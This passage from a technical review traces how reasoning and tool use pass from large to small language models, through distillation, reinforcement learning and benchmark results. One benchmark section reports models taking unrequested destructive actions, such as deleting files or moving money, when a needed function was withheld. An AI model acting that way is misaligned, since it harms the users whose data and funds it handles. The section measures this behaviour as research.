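$$\min\left(L_{\text{no call}},\; L_{\text{call without result}}\right) - L_{\text{call with result}} \geq \tau$$

A tool call was kept only if it lowered L, the model's prediction error on the text that follows, by at least a cut-off τ. Dividing 735 by 499 in a text that went on to state the answer lowered the error by 1.59. Dividing 85 patients by 23 raised it slightly, so that call was discarded. GPT-J was then fine-tuned on the text with the remaining calls included.

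On SVAMP, a set of simple word problems, GPT-J's score rose from 5.2% to 29.4%, compared with 10.0% for the 175B GPT-3. With the calculator switched off, the fine-tuned model scored only 6.3%, so nearly all of the gain came from the calculator, which adds nothing to the model's training compute. But the software made tool calls more frequent by starting one whenever a call was among the ten most likely next tokens. On one set of factual questions, the model made a call 98% of the time under this rule, compared with 40% when a call had to be the most likely token.

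Schick and colleagues repeated the experiment with three tools and four GPT-2 models of 124M to 1.6B parameters. They report that the ability to benefit from tools "only emerges at around 775M parameters". The 124M and 355M models did about equally well with and without tools, except for Wikipedia search, which they thought was easier to use. The 775M threshold applies to models already trained on tool calls, and is about one-eightieth of the 62B parameters at which prompted ReAct still did badly. The tasks were also much easier than ReAct's. Toolformer could make only one call per input and could not pass the result of one tool to another.

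### Distilling single plans and whole runs

In 2023 two projects, Gorilla and ToolLLM, fine-tuned open models to call a wide range of real-world functions, more than 16,000 in ToolLLM's case. *TinyAgent* (2024) describes a narrower project at the University of California, Berkeley, which used 16 functions for a Mac, such as sending an email or creating a calendar event. GPT-4-Turbo wrote about 80,000 training requests, each with a plan of the calls needed to carry it out, for about $500. The training prompts also listed functions the request did not need, so the models learned to choose the relevant ones.

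Before this training, small models picked the wrong functions, made up names, or made syntax errors. The training raised the success rate of a 1.1B model from 12.7% to 78.9% and that of a 7B model from 41.3% to 83.1%, narrowing the gap between them from 29 points to 4. GPT-4-Turbo scored 79.1%.

The comparison with GPT-4-Turbo favors the small models, because the test requests came from the same generator as their training data. The scoring is also fairly lenient, since a plan needs the right functions in the right order but not the right inputs. And the models wrote each plan in a single step, so they never had to react to an unexpected result.

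Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling LLM Agent into Small Models with Retrieval and Code Tools*, distilled whole runs, in which the model does have to react. Their teacher, a 32B Qwen2.5 model, worked on 1,000 HotpotQA questions and 2,000 mathematics problems. At each step it wrote a thought and some Python code, which could calculate or search Wikipedia, and then read the output. The researchers discarded runs that ended in a wrong answer and trained students of 0.5B to 7B to reproduce the thoughts and the code. They left the outputs out of the training loss, since those come from the tools. For comparison, they trained the same students on the teacher's chains of thought, without tools. These are average scores on eight tests, four factual and four mathematical:

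| Qwen2.5 model | Prompted to reason | Prompted to use tools | Trained on reasoning text | Trained on tool-use runs | Tool-use runs, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 11.0% | 1.8% | 13.6% | 19.2% | 21.9% |
| 1.5B | 20.3% | 7.9% | 21.2% | 28.0% | 30.5% |
| 3B | 29.2% | 21.2% | 27.7% | 33.6% | 36.6% |
| 7B | 33.2% | 36.5% | 33.5% | 39.9% | 42.6% |
| 32B (teacher) | 39.5% | 46.0% | – | – | – |

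In the two prompted columns, asking for tool use lowered the scores of models up to 3B and raised those of the 7B and 32B models, the same pattern as for chain of thought in the 2022 table. A researcher who tested only prompting would have concluded that tool use emerges at 7B. Once the models were trained on tool-use runs, tools helped at every size, down to 0.5B.

The last column shows results with two refinements. The teacher began each run with the first step of its ordinary chain of thought, because it had reasoned less carefully when prompted as an agent. At test time, the student wrote eight versions of every step. The software dropped any code that failed and kept the most common result. With both refinements, each student did at least as well as the next larger one trained on reasoning text, though it used more compute per answer.

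Some of the advantage comes from having documents to read. On HotpotQA, the 1.5B student scored 23.8% after training on reasoning text, 37.6% when it was also given Wikipedia passages with the question, and 43.0% when it ran its own searches. On MuSiQue, where a question links three facts, the supplied passages raised its score only from 2.0% to 4.2%, while running its own searches raised it to 9.0%. A likely reason is that the second search query depends on the result of the first.

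On MATH-500, the 7B student scored 62.2% after training on tool-use runs, compared with 72.6% after training on reasoning text. Kang and colleagues suspect that Qwen2.5 had already been trained on so many written solutions to such problems that using code was no improvement. The smallest students wrote more code that failed to run and tended to rely on the first document they found instead of searching again. No run in this study was longer than five steps.

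### Small and large models in 2026

BFCL now includes conversations in which a user makes several requests in a row to simulated services, such as a file system or a trading account. The official score depends on the service's final state, not on the steps the model took to reach it. *CAREFUL-Bench* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) tested small models and two Anthropic models on these conversations. It added a stricter score that also fails a model for repeating an action such as posting a message, or for taking a destructive action nobody requested, such as deleting a file or moving money.

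| Model | Official score | Stricter score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 4.6% | 4.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 13.5% | 11.0% |
| xLAM-2-3B | 58.1% | 48.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 21.9% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.4% | 36.1% |
| Granite-3.2-8B | 6.4% | 5.6% |
| Llama-xLAM-2-8B | 70.1% | 53.6% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 49.1% | 43.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 64.9% | 59.1% |

The two xLAM models specialize in function calling, and the 3B one scores higher than a general 8B model. The 8B xLAM model beats Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the official score but falls behind it on the stricter one. Sonnet is not Anthropic's strongest model, but Kovalenko and Redchych's $100 budget did not cover Opus 5.5 or Fable 5.1. Most of the 8B xLAM model's unrequested actions came in conversations where the researchers had withheld a function or a detail that the task needed. Without the right function, it often called a destructive one instead.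 Labelling the destructive functions as such made no measurable difference to any of the eight models tested this way.

τ²-bench, another widely used test, is closer to a real job. As *Write, Execute, Refine* (2026) explains, the model acts as a customer-service agent for an airline, a shop or a telecom company. It has to follow the company's written policy while talking to a customer played by another language model. In the telecom tasks, some steps are ones that only the customer can carry out, so the agent has to explain them.

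Hu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory2Gym*, fine-tuned five Qwen3 models on between 11,600 and 19,900 runs of such tasks:

| Model | τ²-bench before | τ²-bench after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 23.3% | 37.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.2% | 69.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 25.0% | 74.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 25.0% | 80.8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 28.3% | 84.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.3% | – |

Before training on the runs, the 30B model scored five points higher than the 1.7B model. The training raised every model's score by about fifty points, except for the smallest model, which gained 14. Size seems to have limited how much these models could learn from the runs more than what they could do without them.

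Hu and colleagues trained student models to imitate only those teacher actions that the visible conversation justified. A run can succeed because the teacher used an order number that the student could not have seen, and copying that step would teach the student to guess. When a call failed, they left it in the text as context but trained the student only on the recovery that followed. Such recoveries appeared in just 10% of their 34,772 candidate runs, so they designed extra tasks to produce more.

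The "after" column probably overstates how well the models would do elsewhere, because the training runs came from the same kinds of environment as the test. Hu and colleagues also ran each task only once and took the scores for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 from published reports.

General-purpose small models have also improved on τ²-bench. Qwen, Alibaba's model team, reports scores of 79.9% for Qwen3.5-4B and 79.1% for Qwen3.5-9B. In March, Artificial Analysis (2026) rated them the most capable models under 5B and 10B parameters, respectively. But they score only 22.0% and 29.8% on VITA-Bench, another agent test, and Qwen reports 17.6% and 18.0% on a third, DeepPlanning. A high τ²-bench score therefore does not reliably predict how well a small model will handle an unfamiliar long task.

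### Single calls compared with long tasks

Skill at single tool calls does not automatically carry over to long tasks. Hu and colleagues' 8B model matched another 8B agent model on BFCL but scored 47.5 points higher on τ²-bench. *UniToolCall* (2026) reports that fine-tuning raised an 8B model's score on single-call tasks by about 26 points. Almost every model still scored zero on multi-turn conversations, where one wrong call failed the whole conversation. By the second turn, 50% of runs with this fine-tuning were free of errors, compared with 3.3% of runs without it.

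Reinforcement learning has had uneven results. In *Synthesize and Reward* (2026), training with live tools raised Qwen3-4B's score on BFCL's conversations from 18.8% to 29.0%, but raised its τ²-bench score by only 3.6 points. An 8B model gained less than a point on BFCL.

Part of the difficulty is plain arithmetic, the same as for an answer of many tokens. Llama-xLAM-2-8B succeeds in 77% of BFCL's basic conversations, in which it takes about ten steps. Suppose that each step goes right with the same probability p, and that any error ruins the task. Then

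$$p^{10} = 0.77, \qquad p \approx 0.974$$

and the model goes wrong on 2.6% of its steps. On a task of 50 steps it would succeed 0.77⁵ ≈ 27% of the time, and on one of 100 steps 0.77¹⁰ ≈ 7%. To succeed 77% of the time over 100 steps, it would have to cut its errors to 0.26% of steps. A small model can therefore be nearly as good as a large one at each step and still be far behind on long tasks.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested language models on a task that needs no planning or knowledge. The model gets a list of words with a number for each. Every turn names one word, and the model adds its number to a running total. Apart from the two 4B models, all the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models they tried, up to 32B, were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even the best model, the 32B Qwen3, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns, and smaller models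 failed sooner.

The models did worse than the simple formula predicts because their error rate rose as they went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns, and the models then made more mistakes of their own. Larger models were just as prone to this, but models that reason before they answer were not. Small models can learn to reason at length.

It is less clear how the failure rate changes during realistic tasks. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant failure rate fitted data on software tasks well. On that model, the tasks an agent completes 80% of the time are about a third as long as those it completes half the time. Ord has since concluded that the rate probably falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that curves of success against task length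 cannot show whether this is true. If some tasks are harder for the agent than others, the average failure rate will appear to fall even when it is constant within every task. Repeating the same tasks many times would distinguish the two explanations.

The formula also assumes that a model never recovers from an error, and many agents do recover poorly. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, cites web agents that completed 40–50% of short tasks but under 10% of the same tasks when set within a longer history. But training can improve recovery. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) attributes the gains from reinforcement learning on whole tasks mainly to persisting longer and recovering from errors, rather than to consistently better single steps.

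Tools can also make reasoning steps more reliable. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) tested two 8B models on arithmetic expressions, which they worked out either in a chain of thought or through repeated tool calls. With 30 operators, the tool calls raised accuracy by 18 points for Qwen3-8B and 23 for Llama 3.1 8B. On short expressions, they sometimes made no difference or lowered accuracy, because each call was another chance to make a mistake.

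## Why small models can learn these abilities, and where the learning stops

Small models have learned to reason in steps, to use tools and, less reliably, to correct their own work. There are four main explanations. The ability may already be latent in the model and need only a little training to bring it out. Reasoning traces may supply intermediate steps that ordinary text leaves out. A small model may have room for one ability, but not for everything a large model can do. Finally, abilities may depend on how well a model predicts text, which a small model can improve by training for longer. These explanations are compatible, and each fits part of the evidence. Under all four, a small model still can't store as many facts as a large one.

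### Training on about a thousand examples

If an ability is latent, a very small dataset should be enough to bring it out. Two studies from early 2025 tested this on the same model, the 32B version of Qwen2.5 that Alibaba had fine-tuned to follow instructions.

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, collected 59,029 questions, most of them mathematical, and had Google's Gemini write a reasoning trace for each. They selected 1,000 questions from 50 subjects, favouring long traces and questions that Qwen models got wrong. Training took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs and raised the model's AIME 2024 score from 26.7% to 50.0%. Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, picked 817 problems out of tens of millions, with solutions from human experts and from strong models such as R1. Their AIME 2024 score rose from 16.5% to 57.1%. The model also improved from 27.3% to 75.4% on a Chinese school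 competition, although none of the training problems were in Chinese. (The two starting scores differ partly because Muennighoff and colleagues tested each problem once, while Ye and colleagues averaged 16 attempts.)

Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the model was already exposed to a great deal of reasoning during its main training run, and that fine-tuning "just activates it". *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) draws the same conclusion. The *s1* data supports this view, since only 53.6% of the traces ended in a correct answer. If the model had been learning mathematics from the traces, so many wrong ones should have done more harm.

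In a more direct test, Ye and colleagues trained the older Qwen1.5-32B on the same 817 examples. It has the same size and architecture as Qwen2.5-32B, but Alibaba had trained it on less mathematical text and code, and of lower quality. The older model scored 10.0% on AIME 2024 and 60.4% on MATH-500, while the newer one scored 57.1% and 94.8%. The examples worked well only in the model with the stronger earlier training, and size can't explain the difference because it was the same in both.

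This is good evidence for latent ability at 32B, but it doesn't show that a thousand examples would be enough for a model under 10B. Even at 32B, a thousand examples did not bring out everything, since DeepSeek's distilled 32B model, trained on 800,000 examples, scored higher, at 72.6%. The number of examples may not be the main reason for that gap. When Muennighoff and colleagues trained on all 59,000 of their examples, they got 53.3%, which was not significantly different from their result with 1,000.

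### Steps that ordinary text leaves out

Written text often gives a result without the steps that led to it. A model that has to write the result immediately must do the whole calculation before its first token, but one that has learned from reasoning traces can do it one small step at a time.

*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) tested a 1.5B Qwen2.5 model on arithmetic that uses only the numbers 0 to 10 and wraps from 10 back to 0, as a clock wraps from 12 back to 1. Starting from 7, the instructions "add 3, add 10, multiply by 4" give 10, then 9, then 3. The researchers also replaced the numbers with shuffled labels so that the model could rely less on arithmetic it had already learned.

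A short calculation shows how much the written steps help. Suppose each step adds or multiplies by one of the ten non-zero numbers, which makes 20 possible operations. There are then

$$11 \times 20 = 220 \qquad \text{single steps, but} \qquad 11 \times 20^5 \approx 35 \text{ million}$$

different five-step problems. A model that writes out its steps needs to learn only the 220 results and how to apply them in order. After training on 2,048 worked solutions, the 1.5B model solved nearly all new problems of two to five steps, as long as the solutions it had learned from suited the type of problem.

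In the first type of problem, the model had to work out the result from a known starting number, and in the second, it had to find the starting number from the result. Models that learned to work forwards got about 100% on the first type and 60–65% on the second. Models that learned to work backwards from the result got 55–60% on the first type and about 100% on the second. Both groups had the same problems and answers, so the difference came entirely from the steps they learned.

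The same holds for ordinary mathematics. Ye and colleagues sorted solutions to the same 500 problems into five levels of quality. A model trained on the clearest and most carefully checked solutions scored about 15 points higher on AIME 2024 than one trained on the poorest. Training the 32B model on 100,000 ordinary solutions from a public collection instead lowered its score from 16.5% to 6.5%.

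Writing out steps helps less when a question doesn't need them, which may be why training on reasoning traces sometimes lowered small models' scores on questions of everyday knowledge. More puzzlingly, traces with wrong answers can be very useful, both in *s1* and in Gandhi and colleagues' work on Countdown. The likely reason is that models learn different things from traces depending on what they already know. A model that lacks a procedure learns it from the traces, so the steps have to be right, while a model that already has the procedure learns a habit of working carefully, which it can pick up even from a trace with a wrong answer.

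### What reinforcement learning adds

If most of a reasoning model's ability is latent, reinforcement learning may only make it more reliable. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If it solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then

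$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts (k = 256). Testing with a large k therefore shows whether the model can solve the problem at all, while testing with k = 1 shows how reliably it does.

Models trained with reinforcement learning did better on a single attempt, but the base models (the versions before that training) overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32B base model was about 9 points ahead with 128 attempts per problem. For example, suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training raises the first rate to 90% but lowers the second to zero. Average accuracy rises from 16% to 45%, but the trained model can solve only one of the two problems, however many attempts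 it gets.

A model given many attempts can also guess the right answer. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the 25 hardest GSM8K problems it had solved, and found at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of them.

By contrast, DeepSeek's distilled 7B model clearly outperformed its base model at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation can add new ways of reasoning, while the reinforcement learning of the time could not. If so, latent ability can't fully explain what distilled models can do. But the comparison includes only one distilled model, which was trained on 800,000 examples, so the amount of new data may matter as much as the method.

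Others soon disputed the claim about reinforcement learning. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, trained for longer and reported strategies that the base model did not find even with extensive sampling. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) helps reconcile these findings. The models in that study had already learned to solve artificial problems with 2 to 10 operations. Reinforcement learning made them more reliable on such problems but never raised pass@128. Training on slightly harder problems, with 11 to 14 operations, raised pass@128 on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20 operations. Most of Yue and colleagues' mathematics models were trained on GSM8K and similar datasets, which may have been too easy to expand the range of problems they could solve.

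Reinforcement learning seems mainly to extend a model's ability to combine familiar skills. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of problems so that the second needed the answer to the first. A 4B model trained on these pairs scored 69.4% on chains of three problems, compared with 40.3% after training on single problems. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), Park, Kaur and Arora found that models trained on Countdown could handle more numbers than they had seen in training, and expressions of unfamiliar shapes. In *OMEGA* (2025), however, models that had mastered two skills separately usually failed on problems that needed both, and they almost never found a new kind of solution. That study deliberately left problems that combined the skills out of the training data, which probably explains much of the difference.

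Krishnamurthy and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models on clock-like arithmetic problems of six to nine steps. A model that had already learned to work both forwards and backwards reached at least 95% accuracy and learned which method to use for which problem. Models that had learned only one method got stuck at about 60% and 50%, and none developed the other method. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) therefore recommends first teaching a model the missing skills through further training on text, then using reinforcement learning to combine and strengthen them.

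### Room for one ability

The idea that a small model has room for only a few abilities comes mostly from small models losing some abilities when they are trained on others. For example, the student models that Fu and colleagues trained on school mathematics lost most of their other abilities.

But a model can lose an ability without running out of capacity. The 3B model trained on mathematics lost its reasoning on other tasks almost at once, long before it stopped improving at mathematics. If limited capacity had caused the loss, it should have been more gradual. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on written solutions typically weakened a model's general abilities, while reinforcement learning from the same base model had the least effect on them. The training method therefore causes at least part of the damage.

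Newer small models, such as the 7B K2 Horizon, also have a much broader range of skills. A 7B model can evidently hold several skills at once, though nobody has established how many. Limited capacity explains what small models fail to remember much better than it explains gaps in their skills.

### Training loss instead of size

Developers can also improve a small model before any distillation by training it on more text. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues trained models of 1.5B, 6B and 32B parameters on the same collection of text for 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens. They tested versions saved during training on 12 tasks and compared the scores with training loss. Models of all three sizes scored about the same when they had the same loss.

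On eight of the tasks, scores rose steadily as the loss fell. On the other four (two large exams, and school mathematics in English and in Chinese), scores stayed near chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. The researchers also trained 28 models of 300M to 6B parameters on at most 500 billion tokens, and all of them stayed near chance on those four tasks. A 6B model therefore needed more than 500 billion tokens of training to rise above chance on them, and 3 trillion was enough.

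A threshold in loss can look like a threshold in size. If every model trains on the same number of tokens, its loss L depends on its number of parameters N roughly as

$$L(N) = L_\infty + \left(\frac{N_0}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where L∞, N₀ and α are constants. An ability that requires a loss below η then appears at

$$N = N_0\,(\eta - L_\infty)^{-1/\alpha}$$

A developer can bring a smaller model's loss below η by training it on more text, unless the model is too small to reach that loss at all. The ability therefore doesn't necessarily need N parameters, though someone who compared only these models would conclude that it does.

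This helps explain why the small models of 2025 were much better to start from than those of 2022, but it doesn't explain distillation. Du and colleagues tested only prompted models, and training on a thousand reasoning traces can greatly improve a model's mathematics scores without making it much better at predicting ordinary text. The figure of 2.2 also applies only to their collection of text and way of splitting it into tokens, so it can't serve as a general threshold.

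### Style without facts

Early distilled chatbots could seem closer in ability to the models they imitated than they were. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned models of 1.5B to 13B parameters on ChatGPT's answers, most of them from conversations that users had posted online. Crowdworkers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

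Much of this was style. Before training, the model wrote a list in 13% of the cases in which ChatGPT did, and afterwards in 81%. Nearly all of its answers now had an authoritative tone. When asked how one machine-learning method improves on another, it gave a well-organised answer that was completely wrong. On Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia, the same training made the models worse:

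| Model | Before training | After general conversations | After 6,000 questions like the test's |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |
| ChatGPT | 31 | – | – |

The last column shows results for models trained on data that ChatGPT wrote specifically for this kind of question. This training closed a good part of the gap, so the problem was partly a mismatch between the training data and the test. The researchers suspect that a similar mismatch caused the drop in the middle column, in which case the models had not necessarily forgotten the facts.

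Gudibande and colleagues conclude that a model gets most of its knowledge and abilities from its main training run, and that fine-tuning mostly teaches it to use them. They warn that training a student to repeat facts it never properly learned may teach it to guess. They also found little improvement in programming and problem solving, but their data was mostly ordinary chat, and the long reasoning traces used in 2025 have since taught small models a great deal of mathematics. Their finding about facts has held up better, as the weak trivia score of Mistral's 3B model shows.

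### Short traces and weaker teachers

Small models can also have trouble with reasoning traces that work well for larger ones. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, fine-tuned ten models on solutions to 7,500 competition problems. They compared long traces with short ones, from two different 32B teachers, and then compared ordinary solutions from a 72B teacher with those from a 3B teacher. These are average scores on five mathematics tests for eight of the students:

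| Student | Long traces | Short traces | 72B teacher | 3B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 14.8% | 19.5% | 16.9% | 20.4% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.0% | 34.2% | 32.2% | 33.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 40.3% | 43.4% | 39.7% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.9% | 47.2% | 48.9% | 42.3% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 73.0% | 59.3% | 59.5% | 53.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 15.8% | 19.5% | 16.5% | 18.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.5% | 33.1% | 32.8% | 31.2% |
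| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.2% | 31.5% | 25.6% | 25.1% |

Every student model with 3B parameters or fewer did better with short reasoning traces, and every larger one did better with long traces. Li and colleagues call this the small model learnability gap. The evidence that small students learn better from weaker teachers is more limited. The 3B teacher was better only for students of 0.5B to 1.5B, while both 3B students did slightly better with the 72B teacher.

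The 3B Qwen model scored 45.9% when one in five of its training examples was a long trace and the rest were short, which was higher than with either kind alone. The gap between training on long and short traces was smaller for a 1.5B model that Alibaba had already specialised in mathematics, and larger for models without instruction training. Li and colleagues therefore suspect that small models struggle partly because they know too little about the subject.

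That would explain why others have succeeded with long traces at the same sizes. DeepSeek's 1.5B student started from a mathematics model and trained on over a hundred times as many examples as in this experiment, and VibeThinker-3B also learned from long traces. The learnability gap therefore exists for small datasets and poorly prepared students, but 3B is not a fixed lower limit for long reasoning.

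### How many facts fit

The limit on how many facts a small model can store looks much firmer. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models from scratch on invented biographies, so that they knew exactly how much information the text contained. They measured it in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with both answers equally likely. Models of every size and shape they tried could store about 2 bits per parameter if each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training. When each fact appeared only 100 times, they stored 1 bit per parameter.

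Their biographies make it possible to turn bits into facts. Each person has one of 67,200 birth dates, 200 birth cities, 300 universities, 100 subjects of study, 263 employers and 2 pronouns, all chosen at random. The city where the person works follows from the employer, so it adds nothing. Leaving out the name, one biography contains

$$\log_2(67{,}200 \times 200 \times 300 \times 100 \times 263 \times 2) \approx 48 \text{ bits}$$

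A 7B model can store 7 billion × 2 = 14 billion bits, or about 290 million biographies. The other conditions that Allen-Zhu and Li tested give lower numbers:

| Condition | Bits per parameter | 1B model | 7B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each fact met 1,000 times | 2 | 42 million | 290 million | 2.9 billion |
| Each fact met 100 times | 1 | 21 million | 150 million | 1.5 billion |
| Parameters compressed to 4 bits each | 0.7 | 15 million | 100 million | 1 billion |
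| Met 100 times, among seven times as much junk text | 0.05 | 1 million | 7 million | 74 million |

Compression matters because people often shrink a model's parameters to 4 bits each to run it on a phone or laptop. The loss from junk text, shown in the last row, is a problem for models trained on unfiltered web pages. Marking the useful text with a special token, much as a web address marks a page from Wikipedia, reduced that loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2.

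Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that 14 billion bits is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks. But *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that a model would need about 1,000 billion parameters to memorise every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, in 100 passes through the data. It also cites another study's higher capacity estimate of about 3.6 bits per parameter. The exact limit depends on what counts as a fact and how often it appears in training, but in all these estimates capacity grows in proportion to model size. *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (2024) reports the same linear relationship, fitted to models of up to 38 million parameters and still accurate at about 300 million.

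A model with a tenth of the parameters can therefore store about a tenth as many facts, regardless of which model it learned from. Procedures take much less space. The 220 results in the clock-like arithmetic take up about 760 bits, the same as 16 biographies, and are enough to solve 35 million five-step problems. Competition mathematics needs far more, but the comparison shows why a small model can come close to a large one in reasoning and still fall far behind in knowledge. A search tool makes up for some of the missing knowledge.

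### Whether a transfer disproves emergence

When a model with 1.5 billion parameters learns an ability that once seemed to need 68 billion, some researchers, such as Fu and colleagues, conclude that the ability may never have been emergent. Others, including Ho and colleagues, reply that the 2022 claim of emergence was about prompted models.

The first group is right that the abilities do not inherently require the model sizes in the 2022 table. This holds even without fine-tuning. Du and colleagues note that the 13B LLaMA outperforms the 175B GPT-3 on a large multiple-choice exam, despite being trained with less compute, because its training data was larger and better filtered.

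The second group is right that the 2022 results still stand. The small prompted models tested then had flat scores, and they still do. Wei and colleagues also expected the abilities to appear at smaller sizes over time. But if the claim covers only models trained and prompted in a certain way, it is not evidence that an ability needs scale in general.

Du and colleagues propose defining emergence by training loss instead of model size, which settles part of the dispute. Under this definition, a small model can have an emergent ability if it trains long enough to reach a low loss. The definition still does not account for a small model that learns the ability from a few thousand traces, because its loss on ordinary text need not have fallen.

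Both sides can also agree that in most of these transfers, a large model had the ability first and wrote the examples that taught it to a small one. There were exceptions: people wrote the examples for InstructGPT, and the 6.7B model in the *Toolformer* experiment found its own tool calls. In school mathematics, human-written solutions taught an 11B model almost as well as PaLM's did, so a large model was a convenient source of steps but not a necessary one. Long traces full of checking and backtracking are much rarer in human writing, and for those the small models of 2025 depended on large models that had already learned to reason at length.

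## What the transfers mean for forecasts based on scale

Small models keep acquiring abilities that large ones had first, so anyone who forecasts from model size has to estimate both how large a model will be when an ability first appears and how small a model will have it some years later. A single threshold such as "chain of thought at 68B" doesn't distinguish between these sizes. The first matters mainly for what the leading companies can build, and the second for how many other people can run a model that has the ability.

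### What a curve of prompted scores can predict

Suppose a forecaster in early 2022 had plotted the scores of prompted LaMDA models on math word problems. The curve would have been a fair guide to what a larger LaMDA could do. But it could not have predicted that a 760M model would soon beat the 137B LaMDA on GSM8K, because the small model learned from reasoning traces that no LaMDA model had trained on. A curve like this holds the training method fixed, so it can at most help predict how larger models trained the same way will perform. It can't predict the smallest model size sufficient for an ability, because that size falls when developers change the method.

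Forecasts based on scale often can't predict the scale at which an ability will emerge. If every existing model scores at chance, the curve is flat and doesn't show where it will start to rise. Finer scoring sometimes helps, as Schaeffer and colleagues showed for arithmetic, but not always. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) scored two multiple-choice tests by the probability that models gave to the right answer, and the curves were still flat before they jumped.

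### Using fine-tuning to see further ahead

Snell and colleagues found a way to use models that still score at chance to estimate when prompting will start to work. Fine-tuning on a task lifts models above chance at an earlier point than prompting does, and more data moves that point towards weaker models. They measured how the point moves with the amount of data, then worked backwards to estimate it for prompting, which is roughly like fine-tuning on a handful of examples. They used OpenLLaMA, an open copy of Meta's LLaMA, in sizes of 3B, 7B and 13B.

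1. *Collect weak models.* They took versions of the 3B model saved at different stages of its main training run. Like Du and colleagues, they measured each version by its training loss L instead of its size.
2. *Fine-tune each one on the task.* They used the full training set and random fractions of it, down to a few hundred examples.
3. *Find where the scores start to rise.* For each amount of data, they fitted a line that is flat at first and then slopes upwards:

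$$\text{score} = B + A \cdot \max(E - L,\, 0)$$

Here B is the score of a model without the ability, A is the slope, and E is the loss at which the ability appears. A higher E means a weaker model can have the ability.

4. *Fit how E moves with the number of examples D.* A power of the logarithm worked best, where k, α and C are constants fitted to the data:

$$E(D) = k\,(\log D)^{\alpha} + C$$

5. *Extrapolate back to prompting.* They set D to the number of solved examples in the prompt.

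Suppose, for example, that α is 1 and that scores start to rise at a loss of 2.1 with 6,400 training examples, 2.0 with 800 and 1.9 with 100. Each eightfold cut in data lowers this threshold by 0.1. Going from 100 examples to the five in a prompt is a twentyfold cut, so the method predicts that a prompted model will show the ability at a loss of about 1.76. Forecasters can make this prediction before any model reaches that loss.

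Snell and colleagues checked their predictions against the 7B and 13B models, which do show the abilities when prompted. On all four tests, the prediction was within 0.1 of the true loss. They then left out the best of the 3B versions to find out how early the method would have worked:

| Test | Furthest successful prediction, in training compute |
|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 4.3 times ahead |
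| GSM8K (math word problems) | 3.9 times ahead |
| CoLA (whether a sentence is grammatical) | 2.3 times ahead |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 1.9 times ahead |

A factor of four in compute gives little warning. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute used for notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. At that pace, the method gives about a year's warning on the first two tests and six or seven months' on the others. By contrast, for abilities that small models already show, OpenAI has predicted scores from models with a thousandth of the compute. Snell and colleagues' method was also somewhat erratic. On GSM8K, one prediction failed even though another made with weaker models had succeeded, which they attribute to noise.

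They also tried a harder case, a set of programming problems called APPS, on which all three Llama 2 models scored close to zero. They predicted that a prompted Llama 2 would start to solve the problems at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody can check this, because the largest Llama 2 that Meta released has 70 billion. The forecast applied only to larger models trained in the same way as Llama 2, and Snell and colleagues warn that their method may not transfer to models trained by distillation. A model trained differently can program with far fewer parameters. VibeThinker-3B, with about a hundredth of the predicted number, now solves most of the problems in LiveCodeBench, a different programming test.

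The researchers' intermediate results help estimate the smallest scale sufficient for a task. The weakest model that learns the task from the full training set gives an upper limit on that scale, and better data could lower the limit further. The researchers treated these results as a step towards predicting prompted scores, but forecasters interested in small models should report them too.

### How fast the compute requirement falls

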